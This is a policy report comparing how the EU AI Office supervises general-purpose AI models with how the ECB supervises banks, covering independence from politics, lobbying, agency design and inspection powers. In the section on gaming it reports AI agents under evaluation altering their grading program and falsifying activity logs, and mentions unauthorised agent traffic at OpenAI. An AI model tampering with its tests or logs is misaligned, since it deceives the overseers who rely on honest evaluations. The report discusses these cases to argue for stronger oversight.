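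The head of the AI Office signs none of these documents. The European Commission can delegate only "management or administrative acts of a routine and recurring nature" to a Commissioner or a Director-General. A request for information might qualify. According to Mätzler, the AI Office titled its August letters "Simple request for information". A large fine or the recall of a model would hardly be routine. Even someone with delegated power must first consider whether the matter is political enough to go to all the Commissioners.

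A Commissioner who has received such a power can pass it on to a Director-General, but officials below that level can receive it only for grants and contracts. The head of the AI Office, which is part of a Directorate-General, ranks below the Director-General and so cannot adopt an enforcement decision under delegated authority. The Commission keeps its registers of delegations on its intranet, so outsiders cannot easily find out which AI Act decisions it has delegated.

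The ECB and the Commission both treat silence as consent, but they differ mainly in who can interrupt the process. At the ECB, the Governing Council has to object as a body. In the Commission's ordinary written procedure, a single Commissioner can suspend a draft by sending the Secretary-General a reasoned request. The draft can still go to a meeting, but the President sets the agenda. The Secretary-General also checks that drafts fit the Commission's priorities and alerts the President to the most important ones. These rules are sensible for a government-like body that has to act consistently across many policies, but they also let people with other responsibilities delay a case against an AI company facing a fine at several points, without having to say publicly why.

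### Interest rates and bank supervision

The ECB has a conflict of purpose too, because it sets interest rates for the euro area. Higher rates reduce the value of bonds that banks already own, and the ECB knows from its supervision which banks would suffer most, so it might keep rates too low to protect them. It might also be slow to declare a bank unsound if, as central bank, it had lent that bank money.

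Article 25 of Regulation 1024/2013 requires the ECB to keep bank supervision separate from monetary policy. Supervisory staff have their own reporting lines, and the Governing Council must hold separate meetings with separate agendas for the two. The four ECB representatives on the Supervisory Board may not have duties directly related to monetary policy.

The separation between monetary policy and supervision is weaker at the top, since the same people attend Governing Council meetings on both. Under Article 26, the Council is expected to mention any monetary policy concerns when it explains an objection to a draft supervisory decision. It can therefore block a decision about a bank because of concerns about interest rates, despite the rule that monetary policy must not determine supervision. The ECB raised its main deposit rate by 4.5 percentage points between July 2022 and September 2023,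 so concern for banks' bond losses evidently did not prevent a steep increase. But higher rates also raised many banks' profits, so this was a mild test of the conflict between the two roles.

### Promoting AI and negotiating trade

The AI Office has a conflict because it must also promote trustworthy AI, which under its founding decision includes supporting the EU's competitiveness and working with start-ups. Enforcement can help with these aims, because customers may buy more AI if they trust it, but the two conflict when a promising European company breaks the rules. Neither the AI Act nor the founding decision requires separate reporting lines for the staff who promote AI and the staff who enforce the rules, as Article 25 of the SSM Regulation does for the ECB's supervisors and its other staff.

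The Commission's trade role adds a second conflict. It negotiates trade agreements for the whole EU, including with the United States, where most of the best-known model providers are based. The think tank Bruegel reports that the US government openly asked for concessions on digital regulation in return for lower steel tariffs, and that Commission vice-president Teresa Ribera accused it of blackmail. Bruegel also lists earlier cases in which the Commission gave way. In 2021 it suspended work on an EU digital levy after American pressure, and in 2024 it dropped sovereignty requirements from a planned certification scheme for cloud services. Both were policy proposals, which the Commission was entitled to change for political reasons, but it is not free to ignore evidence that a particular company broke the law.

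Bruegel's paper also warns of the opposite danger, that the Commission might punish foreign companies too harshly to make Europe less dependent on them. An American provider may therefore worry about the Office's task of promoting European AI, while a critic in Brussels worries that the Commission will be lenient with the same provider to avoid tariffs. A separate authority with a single purpose could reassure both.

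### The delayed Google fine

The best-known recent evidence of political pressure concerns the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU competition-style law for the largest technology platforms, rather than the AI Act. In early 2026 the newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the Commission had decided to delay a fine on Google, apparently at the personal direction of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. Civil society groups protested in a letter of 5 May, published by Check My Ads (2026), but acknowledged that nobody had confirmed the decision. According to PPC Land's *EU set to hit Google with record DMA fine before summer recess*, the Austrian newspaper Der Standard reported later that month that the case had been ready internally for some time and that von der Leyen had held back the fine to avoid antagonising President Trump.

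In *Europe’s Digital Rules Need an Independent Enforcer* (2026), Kai Zenner, an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, and the technology analyst Maria Koomen state as fact that von der Leyen "personally directed the delay". Their claim goes further than the letter's cautious wording, and it relies on the same newspaper's reporting.

The European Commission eventually fined Google on 23 July 2026. Its *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) lists €460 million for favouring Google's own services in search results and €430 million for restrictions in the Google Play app store. Axios' *EU hits Google with $1 billion antitrust fine* (2026) reports that the decision came a day before an expected round of US tariffs and after the US trade representative had warned the EU to stop penalising American technology companies. If von der Leyen did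 delay the case, the Commission still imposed the fines when retaliation was a serious possibility. The episode is therefore evidence that politics can affect the timing of enforcement, but much weaker evidence that it can prevent a fine altogether.

That case is relevant to AI because the same Commissioners would decide on a fine for a model provider. No comparable case has arisen under the AI Act so far. In March 2026 Bruegel found no evidence that the Commission had wrongly enforced the DMA, the DSA or the AI Act, but cautioned that improper inaction is hard to prove, because outsiders rarely know which investigations the Commission could have opened. Virkkunen has publicly promised to keep enforcing EU rules on AI despite American resistance, according to Uuk. In the same newsletter, Uuk relays a New York Times report that von der Leyen and her colleagues had yet to decide whether to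 regulate AI more strictly, given the possible economic and geopolitical harm. That decision was about future policy, but the same people also decide individual cases.

### Influence from industry

Companies can influence an authority without a government's help. Supervisors may grow close to a firm they deal with every day, and companies can lobby the people who take the decisions. According to *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026), technology companies' spending on lobbying in Brussels rose from €97 million in 2021 to €151 million in 2025, and the five largest American platforms had more than one meeting a day with the Commission. Many of those meetings presumably concerned legislation, on which companies have a right to be heard. But when the same institution writes the rules and enforces them, a company can use a meeting about legislation to build goodwill for when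 the rules are enforced.

Lobbying can influence bank supervisors. Bruegel cites research by Thomas Lambert on American banks, which found that regulators were 44.7% less likely to start enforcement action against banks that lobbied them. Banks that lobby may differ from others in ways that also affect enforcement, so the figure does not isolate the effect of lobbying. A study of competition authorities in 30 developed countries found that formally independent ones had a better reputation for the quality of their work. Other studies found that this benefit disappeared if a government kept control in practice.

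The ECB has a published code of conduct for staff and managers in bank supervision, which covers conflicts of interest. The Commission requires members of the scientific panel to be independent of providers, and it also checks the independence of the outside experts it hires to evaluate models. Under its implementing regulation, it considers whether an expert has had contracts with the provider concerned, or any other provider, in at least the 12 months before the evaluation. These rules address personal conflicts of interest but do little about an institution's wish to stay on good terms with a major investor.

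### The case for keeping the AI Office inside the Commission

An AI enforcer may have to decide whether to withdraw a model that millions of people use because of a risk that experts cannot measure well. There is a good democratic argument for leaving this to politicians whom Parliament approved and can dismiss. An independent board would be better protected from improper pressure, but also from voters who reasonably disagreed with how much risk it accepted. Central banks face the same objection, and the usual reply is that legislators have given them a narrow goal, but limiting "systemic risk" from AI is still a much vaguer goal than keeping a bank solvent.

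The AI Office also gains direct legal power from being part of the Commission. As Christoph notes, the Commission fines model providers itself, which avoids the fragmentation across 27 national systems that has slowed enforcement of EU data protection law. A separate EU agency could also act centrally, but it would first need a law giving it powers, and companies would probably challenge the limits of those powers in court.

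Speed is another advantage, especially in an emergency. Under the implementing regulation, the European Commission can order interim measures before it opens fining proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests covered by the AI Act. It needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement to do so, and the measures can include keeping the model off the market. With the President's consent, the Commissioners can adopt an urgent written decision in less than three working days. The AI Office also started quickly because the Commission could use existing staff and offices. By comparison, Bruegel expects the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) to need about four years from its creation in June 2024 to become fully operational.

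Bruegel recommends an independent agency for the DSA but would leave the AI Act with the Commission for now. AI rules are still changing, and officials who enforce them can use their experience when they help to draft new ones. The Commission's first proposal for the AI Act, in 2021, had no provisions on general-purpose models. Legislators added them only after ChatGPT appeared, and the 2026 Omnibus changed the Act again before all of it applied. If enforcement moved to an agency, the Commission would lose much of the expertise it needs to draft rules.

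Zenner and Koomen doubt that keeping everything in one institution improves coordination much. They report that the AI Office and the Commission's teams for the DMA and the DSA have struggled to work together even on shared problems such as deepfakes. This weakens one practical argument for the present arrangement, but not the democratic argument, which does not depend on how well the departments cooperate.

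### The Meroni doctrine

Legislators who wanted an independent AI enforcer would have to respect the Meroni doctrine, a legal limit on delegating powers that dates from a 1958 case. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, had let private-law bodies run a scheme that charged steelmakers a levy to keep down the price of imported scrap. Meroni, an Italian steel company, contested its bill, and the Court of Justice sided with it. The Court held that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive powers under its own supervision, but not wide discretion, because that would shift policy choices away from those the treaty had made responsible.

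For decades, the doctrine discouraged legislators from giving EU agencies real power over companies. The Court relaxed it in January 2014 in a case about short selling. Short sellers sell borrowed shares and hope to buy them back for less. EU legislators had allowed the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) to ban the practice in an emergency, and the United Kingdom argued that this gave the agency too much discretion. The Court disagreed, because ESMA could act only if there was a threat to financial markets and national authorities had not dealt with it adequately, and because courts could review whether ESMA had met these conditions.

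Since then, agencies have been allowed to exercise some discretion if the law sets objective criteria and courts can check that they follow those criteria. Legislators relied on this when they created AMLA, which will directly supervise 40 financial groups and can impose fines.

The ECB avoids the problem because no other institution delegated its supervisory powers to it. The EU treaties establish the ECB and, in Article 127(6), provide for its role in bank supervision. But they also restrict who may take decisions, so the ECB's Supervisory Board needs the Governing Council's consent. Giving an AI authority the same protection would require a treaty amendment, which every member state would have to agree to.

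How much discretion an AI enforcer needs is debatable. Bruegel considers the legal risk lower for the AI Act than for the DMA, because the Act is mainly product regulation and the enforcer largely checks compliance with standards. This is convincing for duties such as documenting a model, but less so for systemic-risk models, where the enforcer has to judge whether a company has done enough against dangers such as the loss of human control. Bruegel concedes that such assessments are complex and may involve some subjectivity. A carefully written law could list the evidence an agency must collect and the thresholds at which it may act, but experts would first have to agree on those thresholds.

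### Proposals for an independent AI enforcer

In late 2022, before the AI Act became law, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, who were leading Parliament's work on it, proposed an AI Office with its own legal personality, money and staff, according to Competition Policy International's *MEPs Push For New Office To Enforce The EU’s AI Rulebook*. The office would have been independent but accountable to Parliament and the Council. Some conservative members had already objected to the cost of an AI agency. DIGITAL SME, an association of small technology companies, supported the plan in *The case for an EU AI Agency*, partly because it hoped the agency would help its members find funding. The independent body would then also have promoted AI, which would have created one of the conflicts of purpose that exist today.

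The proposed office also differed from today's AI Office in that its main job would have been to support and coordinate national authorities. It could have issued binding decisions when those authorities disagreed about which of them should handle a case. The rules for general-purpose models came later in the negotiations, so the plan does not show how Parliament would have organised an independent supervisor for companies such as OpenAI.

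*A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) compares three designs: a Commission department, a separate agency, and a hybrid in which a department works closely with one or more agencies. It favours the hybrid as a balance between the other two. A separate agency would reduce the Commission's control over daily work, but the paper notes that most EU agencies keep strong ties to their "parent" department. A legally separate agency may therefore be less independent in practice than its supporters expect.

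Zenner and Koomen have the most detailed current plan. They suggest starting with a forum in which existing EU regulators would coordinate their work. Then, during the EU's 2028–2034 budget period, the European Health and Digital Executive Agency (HaDEA), which manages EU funding programmes, would become a Digital Enforcement Agency. It would enforce the AI Act's rules on models, along with the DMA, the DSA and parts of EU data law. Treaty reform would follow in the long term.

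Much of the design of Zenner and Koomen's proposed agency resembles bank supervision, although they borrow mainly from AMLA, which also uses joint supervisory teams. The agency's teams would combine its own staff with national staff and supervise each company from day to day. An executive board of a chair and five other full-time members would decide on infringements and fines, and the Commission's representative on the board would have no vote. The Commission would shortlist candidates for chair, Parliament would approve one and the Council would make the appointment. Supervisory fees would fund part of the budget. Zenner and Koomen estimate that the agency would need 450 to 500 staff, including about 140 for AI models and data processing, an area in which they count 10 to 14 companies.

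On paper, the agency's board would be freer than the ECB's Supervisory Board, because it could take final decisions itself. But its mandate would be less secure, because legislators could change it as easily as they can amend the AI Act. The Commission would still decide which models pose systemic risk, so it could protect a company by leaving its model out of that stricter class, although the legal presumption based on computing power would make this difficult for the largest models.

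Zenner and Koomen present their plan as a way to avoid a new agency and a standalone legislative proposal. But they say it would need a founding law and amendments to several digital laws, because executive agencies such as HaDEA may not enforce rules against companies. The EU would reuse only HaDEA's offices, its administration and some of its staff. They also admit that combining strong powers with little Commission oversight would leave a constitutional tension that only treaty reform could fully resolve.

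Supporters of an independent enforcement agency argue that it would make foreign threats pointless. Bruegel illustrates this with a game between the EU and the United States. Suppose enforcing a rule gives the EU a gain of 3 and the US a loss of 2, while a tariff war gives the EU a loss of 5 and the US a loss of 4. If the US is certain to retaliate, the EU gets 3 − 5 = −2 by enforcing and 0 by giving way, so it gives way. If an independent agency will enforce the rule whatever happens, the US gets −2 − 4 = −6 with a tariff and −2 without one, so it has no reason to impose the tariff.

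The result depends on different assumptions about the US in the two cases. In the first, it retaliates even though this harms it, and in the second, it stops because of that harm. A government that wanted a reputation for carrying out its threats might impose the tariff in both. It could also put pressure on legislators, who could still weaken the law or the agency. In January 2026 the US State Department threatened Britain with retaliation over Ofcom's investigation of the social network X, even though the British government does not control the regulator's cases. Independence does not prevent threats, as Bruegel's paper accepts. It can still help, because a Commission that cannot stop a case cannot offer to do so in exchange for lower tariffs.

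An agency with its own board and fees would bring the AI Office much closer to the ECB's independence, but the case for creating one now is weaker because the Commission has not yet fined a model provider and the rules for high-risk AI systems do not yet apply. Two smaller changes would be useful in the meantime. Legislators could introduce supervisory fees for the largest model providers, and the Commission could separate the staff who enforce the AI Act from those who promote AI, much as the ECB separates supervision from monetary policy. Article 112 of the AI Act requires the Commission to assess by August 2029 whether a separate EU agency is needed. Because the Commission will be judging its own record as an enforcer, Parliament should also ask for an outside assessment.

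## Who watches each firm from day to day?

Each of the ECB's joint supervisory teams follows one significant bank throughout the year, but the AI Office's published structure includes no team dedicated to a single AI developer. Permanent teams would make sense for the few companies with the most capable models, although the AI Office has too few specialists to copy the ECB's teams in full.

### The joint supervisory team

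The ECB adopted the SSM Framework Regulation in 2014 to organise its work with national supervisors. The regulation requires a team for every significant bank or banking group. Under Article 3, which appears in the ECB's *Legal Framework for Banking Supervision*, the team reviews the bank each year, helps to draft a programme for supervising it and carries out that programme. It also coordinates with the separate staff who inspect the bank.

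An ECB official called the coordinator leads the team. The other members come from the ECB and from the national supervisors of the countries where the group has banks or large branches. According to the ECB's *Supervisory Manual* (2024), a team's size depends on how large, complex and risky the bank is. A national supervisor that sends more than one person names one of them as sub-coordinator. Each sub-coordinator takes charge of a subject or country, and in larger teams they form a core group with the coordinator to divide the work.

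The coordinator generally does not come from the bank's home country, according to the ECB's *Joint Supervisory Teams* page. An Italian bank might therefore have a Finnish coordinator, who is less likely to have studied or worked with the bank's managers. Coordinators serve for three to five years. The other members also rotate, but not all at once, so someone on the team should still remember what the bank promised two years earlier.

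National staff know the local language, law and property market, which an official in Frankfurt would need years to learn. By working in one team, they also see how colleagues from other countries deal with the same problem.

### National staff whom the ECB does not appoint

The ECB is responsible for the composition of each team, but Article 4 of the Framework Regulation lets national supervisors choose which of their staff to send. The ECB can require them to change an appointment, and must agree with them on how much of their staff it can use.

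Team members must follow the coordinator's instructions, which national sub-coordinators may not contradict. But members keep their duties at their national authority, and the ECB expects the sub-coordinators to reflect their own authority's views. A BaFin official on the team for a German bank therefore works for an ECB coordinator but presumably still depends on BaFin for promotion. This matters most when the ECB and BaFin disagree about the bank.

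The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, found in its 2016 audit of the SSM that the ECB relied too heavily on national staff and had too little control over the teams' composition and skills. This criticism may be partly out of date, because the audit covered the system's first years and the ECB reorganised its supervision in 2020, but the rule on appointments has not changed.

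### One bank's supervisory year

Suppose a bank has its head office in Vienna and subsidiaries in Slovakia and Slovenia. A Portuguese coordinator leads a team of ECB staff and supervisors from the three countries. The team decides how closely to watch the bank in 2026 based on the bank's size, complexity and latest risk score. It then writes a plan for the year and sends the bank an outline of the main reviews, inspections and data requests to expect. The team can add work at any time if something worries it.

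The bank regularly reports figures on its loans, capital and liquidity. National supervisors check the figures for errors, and the ECB then compares them with earlier figures and those of similar banks to find anything unusual. This year the figures show that the Slovak subsidiary is quickly increasing its lending to property developers. The team asks for internal credit reports and the latest audit, and questions the head of lending in Bratislava, although nobody has accused the bank of breaking a rule. Credit specialists at the ECB help the team judge whether the bank could absorb the losses if property prices fell.

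Each year, the team typically meets the chief executive, the heads of risk, finance and internal audit, and the chair of the board that oversees the managers at least once. It may also meet the heads of the main business lines. The ECB expects banks to report important developments promptly, without waiting for the next meeting. Halfway through the year, the team sends the bank an updated outline of its plans.

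For the yearly review, the team works mainly with figures from the end of 2025. A computer calculates a first score for the level of each main risk, and the team can adjust the scores within limits, based on what it has learned about the bank. If the team concludes that the controls on property lending are weak, the coordinator explains this to the bank's management before the decision is final. The resulting requirements apply in 2027, when the figures behind them are at least a year old. This is one reason the team cannot simply wait for the next review.

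### Comparing banks with one another

A team that spends years with one bank may no longer notice what is unusual about it. The ECB therefore has specialists who work across banks, on subjects such as credit risk, capital markets and business models. They help the teams with technical questions and organise thematic reviews, in which supervisors put the same questions to many banks at once. One past review covered how boards govern their banks and decide how much risk to take. The ECB also tests how banks would cope with hypothetical shocks. It takes part in an EU-wide exercise every two years and chooses a narrower theme for the years in between, such as climate risk in 2022 and cyberattacks in 2024.

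Another directorate checks the supervisors' work. Before the yearly decisions are final, it compares the scores and measures that teams propose for similar banks. If two banks have a similar weakness but only one would have to hold more capital, the directorate raises this with the teams. The teams may then change their conclusions, but the directorate does not change them itself. It also monitors whether supervisors follow up on the problems they have found. The ECB calls this its "second line of defence", a term from banking, where risk managers check the staff who lend and trade.

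Comparison also makes it harder for a team to treat a bank arbitrarily. So does the legal limit on the ECB's published guides, which can explain how the ECB interprets the rules but cannot add new ones. According to PwC Legal's *ECB-SSM redraws the boundary between prudential rules and supervisory expectations* (2026), the ECB now wants teams to identify the risk to a bank before responding, rather than respond only because the bank has departed from a guide.

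### How the AI Office divides its work

The AI Office's closest equivalent to the bank teams is its AI safety unit, one of six units. The unit had no permanent head until December 2025, when Matthieu Delescluse, an official with two decades of experience in digital policy, got the job (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). The Office had still recruited technical staff, and Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* names three early members of the unit: Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the think tank RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from Britain's AI Security Institute.

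The post of lead scientific adviser was also vacant in December 2025, but Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, has since taken it. He studies how to verify that a system will behave as intended even when its behaviour is partly random. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* describes a broad role that includes the scientific assessment of general-purpose models, testing and innovation. An adviser with such broad duties can improve the Office's methods but can hardly follow a dozen companies closely.

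Published figures for the size of the AI safety unit differ slightly. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament before enforcement began that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the unit. Most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 28 July 2026) counted 36 staff in the evaluation unit. Both figures probably describe the same unit, counted at different times or in different ways.

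Zenner and Koomen estimate that there are about a dozen companies to follow. A unit of 40 people would then have about three people per company, even if nobody spent time developing tests or writing guidance. By comparison, the US Federal Reserve in 2014 had 15 to 20 people working exclusively on each of the eight most important American bank holding companies.

The European Commission's page about the Office lists no team or official assigned to a single developer. Some officials may specialise in particular companies, but the page wouldn't show this because it only describes the structure down to the level of units. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI or Mistral AI has a regular contact in the AI safety unit, or whom that contact would ask for help with a difficult technical question.

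### What providers tell the AI Office

The AI Office receives regular information from the companies that have signed the safety chapter of the Code of Practice. They commit to sending it their framework for managing systemic risks and a report on each new model the chapter covers. They normally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They also report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. These commitments are the closest equivalent in AI to a bank's regular reporting.

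AI companies' reports are harder to compare than banks' reports. Banks fill in the same forms using the same definitions, so a computer can spot an outlier among a hundred banks. AI companies choose many of their own tests and describe the results largely in prose. An official who read one company's reports for several years would get better at noticing what the latest one left out, which is a reason to keep the same official on each company's reports.

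Other people can alert the Office too. 高 describes three channels that the Commission has opened: one for public complaints, one for businesses that build products on a general-purpose model, and a confidential tool for whistleblowers. The whistleblower tool could bring in information that managers would leave out of a report. All three channels depend on somebody noticing a problem and deciding to report it, whereas a bank's supervisory team regularly asks questions without waiting for a complaint.

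### The case for a permanent team at each AI developer's side

Wills argues for supervising AI developers. Others have built on that work, arguing that supervision should also be dedicated, with staff who concentrate on one company, and continuous, with information arriving all year. Their case has five premises: AI companies are complex, they change quickly, they can learn to satisfy fixed reporting requirements, the possible harm is great, and there are few such companies.

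**Complexity.** Large AI developers, like banks, make decisions in ways that outsiders cannot easily see. An official who knew a company well would know who can delay a release and which internal tests its own engineers trust. But supervision is also difficult because the developers do not fully understand their own models. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A supervisor with the same access might have missed it too. Complexity is therefore as much a reason to hire technical specialists as to have permanent teams.

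The same incident is better evidence for continuous supervision. It developed between May and July, so it could have begun and ended between two six-monthly reports. A supervisor in regular contact with the company could at least have asked about the strange traffic in June. Wills adds that supervisors could learn about new capabilities before the public does, and see how developers use AI in their own work. Checks scheduled for a model's release would come too late if the main danger arose while a company was still using the model only internally.

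**Gaming.** A bank that knows its reporting date can sell risky assets the day before and buy them back the day after. A developer that knows which tests it must report can likewise prepare a model for them without making it safer in other situations. AI models can also undermine a test themselves. In the incidents that Rosenbacke and colleagues describe, agents under evaluation altered the program that graded them and falsified their activity logs. The obvious defence is to let officials ask unexpected questions. That doesn't require a permanent team, although people who know the company would probably choose better questions.

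Dedicated supervision is expensive, so it makes sense only where failures could do great harm. Banking crises have repeatedly done such harm, whereas Wills accepts that many of the most serious risks from AI are still speculative. Wills argues that supervision suits this uncertainty because governments can watch closely without imposing strict rules too early. The expense is also modest, since twelve teams of ten people would cost €18 million a year at €150,000 per person. But a levy modelled on the one for large online platforms might not cover this, because its ceiling depends on net income and a loss-making developer would pay nothing.

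The premise that there are few firms to supervise is the easiest to defend at present, because the ECB already manages separate teams for many more. As computing gets cheaper, more companies may build models that cross the AI Act's systemic-risk threshold. The Office could then keep permanent teams for only the largest or riskiest developers, much as the ECB supervises some banks more intensively than others.

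Wills's *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025) argues that governments should use supervision only where no other form of regulation would achieve the aim, where that aim outweighs the danger of giving officials so much discretion, and where supervision could work. The last condition is the least certain for AI, since nobody has yet tried supervising AI developers for long.

The AI Office could try assigning teams to individual developers on a small scale without a new law. Three officials for each of the five most important developers would take up 15 of the roughly 40 people in the safety unit. The other 25 could develop tests, help these teams and compare their conclusions. A team of three could not check everything a large developer does, but it could read every report, meet the company's safety staff regularly and notice when the company's answers changed.

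### Growing too close to the company

Supervisors who deal with the same company every week can come to see its problems the way it does, or hope to work there. Economists and lawyers call both effects capture. Capture is more likely with permanent teams than with occasional checks, because permanent teams depend on trust and long private conversations.

The ECB's defences include rotation, foreign coordinators and comparison between banks, which will probably make an unusually lenient team stand out. The team also cannot take the final decision on its bank. Article 31 of Regulation 1024/2013 requires the ECB to have procedures for preventing conflicts of interest when supervisory staff take another job within two years of leaving.

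These defences have drawbacks. Each time a coordinator leaves, the successor must get to know the bank, and a small national authority may have no second expert on the country's largest bank to send in. Rotation would be harder still for the AI Office. With three people per company, replacing one removes a third of the team's experience, and the most suitable specialists may well have friends or former colleagues at the companies they would supervise. Hiring someone from Google is a sensible way for the Office to understand Google, but that person should probably start by supervising a different company.

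Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest checking whether a supervisor is dependent by asking who can fire the supervisor and who pays the pension. An AI company can neither fire officials at the AI Office nor pay their pensions. The independent evaluators to whom Anthropic has promised permanent, employee-like access are in a different position. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed to bank supervision as a model, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, committed his company to the same first step. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that bank supervisors also have independent funding, a series of increasingly severe measures and the power to act against the bank. The announced plans include none of these.

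In September 2026, the Commission had power over models but no visible team for each company. The companies were offering outside evaluators close daily contact, which might let them notice a problem that the AI Office would otherwise miss. The evaluators had no power to stop anything, but they would be more useful to the AI Office if their agreements allowed them to report problems to it directly.

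Even an independent supervisor may know about a problem and not act firmly enough. The Swiss financial supervisor, FINMA, raised concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed over a weekend in March 2023. Knowing a firm well can help a supervisor notice trouble, but someone more distant may find it easier to decide that warnings are no longer enough.

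### Supervising without a capital ratio

Bank supervisors can start from a number that the bank also accepts. If a bank's capital falls from 15% to 10% of its risk-weighted assets, the supervisors and the bank may disagree about why, but they agree that it fell. No comparable number exists for the safety of an AI model. A model may refuse 99% of dangerous requests in one test and far fewer in another, and the tests may not cover the danger that matters most. Two supervisory teams could therefore judge similar companies quite differently, and a company could reasonably ask what it had to do to satisfy them.

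Bank supervisors also judge things they cannot calculate, such as whether a bank's staff follow its policies in practice. An AI supervisor could similarly examine whether a company investigates warnings promptly and whether its safety staff can delay a release. Capital ratios can also be misleading. Days before Credit Suisse collapsed, the Swiss authorities said that it met its capital requirements.

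Rosenbacke and colleagues propose measuring the time a developer takes to build a new model alongside the time independent experts need to check it. If development speeds up and checking does not, problems from one model may remain unresolved when the next arrives. They call this a warning sign, not a measure of safety, because a long review can still be a bad one. The AI Office could also record how long each company takes to understand an incident after the first sign of it (about two months in the OpenAI case).

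Such measures would help the Office compare companies, but they would not determine how much risk is acceptable. A permanent team may learn exactly how a developer manages risk and still be unable to show that the developer's model is safe. For now, the teams are therefore more useful for finding weak controls than for certifying models.

### Developers based outside the EU

Many leading AI developers have their head offices and most of their safety staff in the United States. The ECB deals with foreign firms too, but an American bank's euro area subsidiary has its own managers, capital and accounts for a joint team to examine. A model provider from outside the EU needs only an authorised representative in the EU. The representative can receive letters and keep documents, but may know little about how the provider's engineers decided to release a model.

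The joint supervisory teams do most of their daily work away from the bank, reading documents, analysing figures and arranging meetings. AI Office staff could do the same and hold the meetings by video, so distance is less of an obstacle than it seems. They would still have to work around a nine-hour time difference with California, and they would miss some casual remarks and find it harder to meet junior engineers without their managers.

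The EU already uses joint teams to oversee technology companies that supply the financial sector. Under its rules on digital risks in finance, one of three EU financial authorities leads the oversight of each critical supplier, such as a large cloud company. The law in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025) provides for joint examination teams with staff from several authorities. Financial firms may keep using a critical supplier from outside the EU only if it sets up a subsidiary in the EU within 12 months of being designated critical. This gives the examiners a local company to deal with, and legislators could place the same requirement on the largest AI developers.

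## What can each supervisor inspect, on the premises and remotely?

The ECB can send inspectors into a bank's offices to read files and question staff. The AI Office can demand documents about a general-purpose model and test the model remotely, but it cannot enter a company's offices to check how the company developed the model. Since July 2026, the AI Office has been able to inspect premises in the EU, but only when supervising certain AI systems.

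### Resident examiners, visiting inspectors and remote access

Some supervisors keep staff permanently at the largest firms. Others send a team for a few weeks or months, or examine a firm's data from their own offices. Most combine these methods, because each gives different information. For example, a bank's data may show that two people approved every large loan, but an inspector who reads the files and talks to staff may find that the second person always signs without reading.

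The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has traditionally kept resident examiners at the largest ones. They can attend meetings, ask for a file the same day and hear about problems informally. But the OCC missed the danger at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when traders in the bank's London office lost more than $6 billion, even though it had about 65 examiners at the bank. A US Senate subcommittee later found that the bank had kept important facts from the OCC, and that the examiners had not followed up on reports showing that the traders were breaking their risk limits.

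The ECB's joint supervisory teams work mainly from Frankfurt and the national supervisors' offices. They have no permanent desks in banks, but the ECB sends separate teams to inspect banks on site. The AI Office has only remote access to general-purpose models. The closest equivalent in AI to an examiner based inside a bank is the outside evaluator to whom Anthropic has promised permanent access, but that evaluator has no public powers.

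### The ECB's legal powers

The ECB's powers to investigate are in Articles 10 to 13 of Regulation 1024/2013. Under Article 10, it can require information, once or at regular intervals, from a bank, its staff and the companies to which the bank outsources work. Article 11 lets it examine books and records, take copies and ask any employee for an explanation. Under Article 12, it can enter business premises. The ECB can use any of these powers without suspecting a breach.

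If a bank refuses to let the inspectors in, the national supervisor must help them, if necessary by sealing rooms and records. Some countries require a judge's permission for such measures. Under Article 13, the judge checks that the ECB's decision is authentic and that the planned measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive. The judge may ask the ECB to explain its reasons but may not decide whether the inspection is necessary or demand the ECB's file. Only the Court of Justice can review whether the ECB's decision is lawful. Otherwise, courts in 21 countries could apply different standards to the same kind of inspection.

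### An inspection from start to finish

In the earlier example of a bank with its head office in Vienna, the joint supervisory team noticed that the Slovak subsidiary was quickly increasing its lending to property developers. The team has the figures and the managers' explanation, but it cannot tell from Frankfurt whether the subsidiary has valued the developers' land realistically. It therefore asks for an inspection, which would normally proceed as follows:

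1. **Decision and team.** The ECB adopts a decision that states the subject and purpose of the inspection. It appoints a head of mission from its own staff or a national supervisor's. This person comes from outside the joint supervisory team, so that people who have accepted the bank's explanations for years do not lead the check on them.
2. **Notice.** The ECB informs the national supervisor and then gives the bank at least five working days' notice. Banks usually hear earlier, because the inspectors need data to prepare. If advance notice would defeat the purpose of the inspection, the team can arrive unannounced.
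3. **Fieldwork.** The inspectors choose a sample of loans themselves. They compare the land valuations with recent sales, trace who approved each loan and interview loan officers as well as their managers.
4. **Report.** The head of mission sends the bank a draft that grades each weakness by its seriousness, and discusses it with the managers. The bank can comment in writing before the report becomes final.
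5. **Follow-up.** The joint supervisory team takes over again. It tells the bank what to correct and by when, through recommendations or a binding decision, and checks whether the bank has done it. The findings also feed into the yearly review, and so possibly into the bank's capital requirement.

The inspectors provide a fresh view, but they know the bank less well than the joint supervisory team and may ask for documents that the team already has. The ECB and the national supervisors have agreed on improvements for 2026, including shorter, more targeted missions, more concise reports and closer coordination between inspectors.

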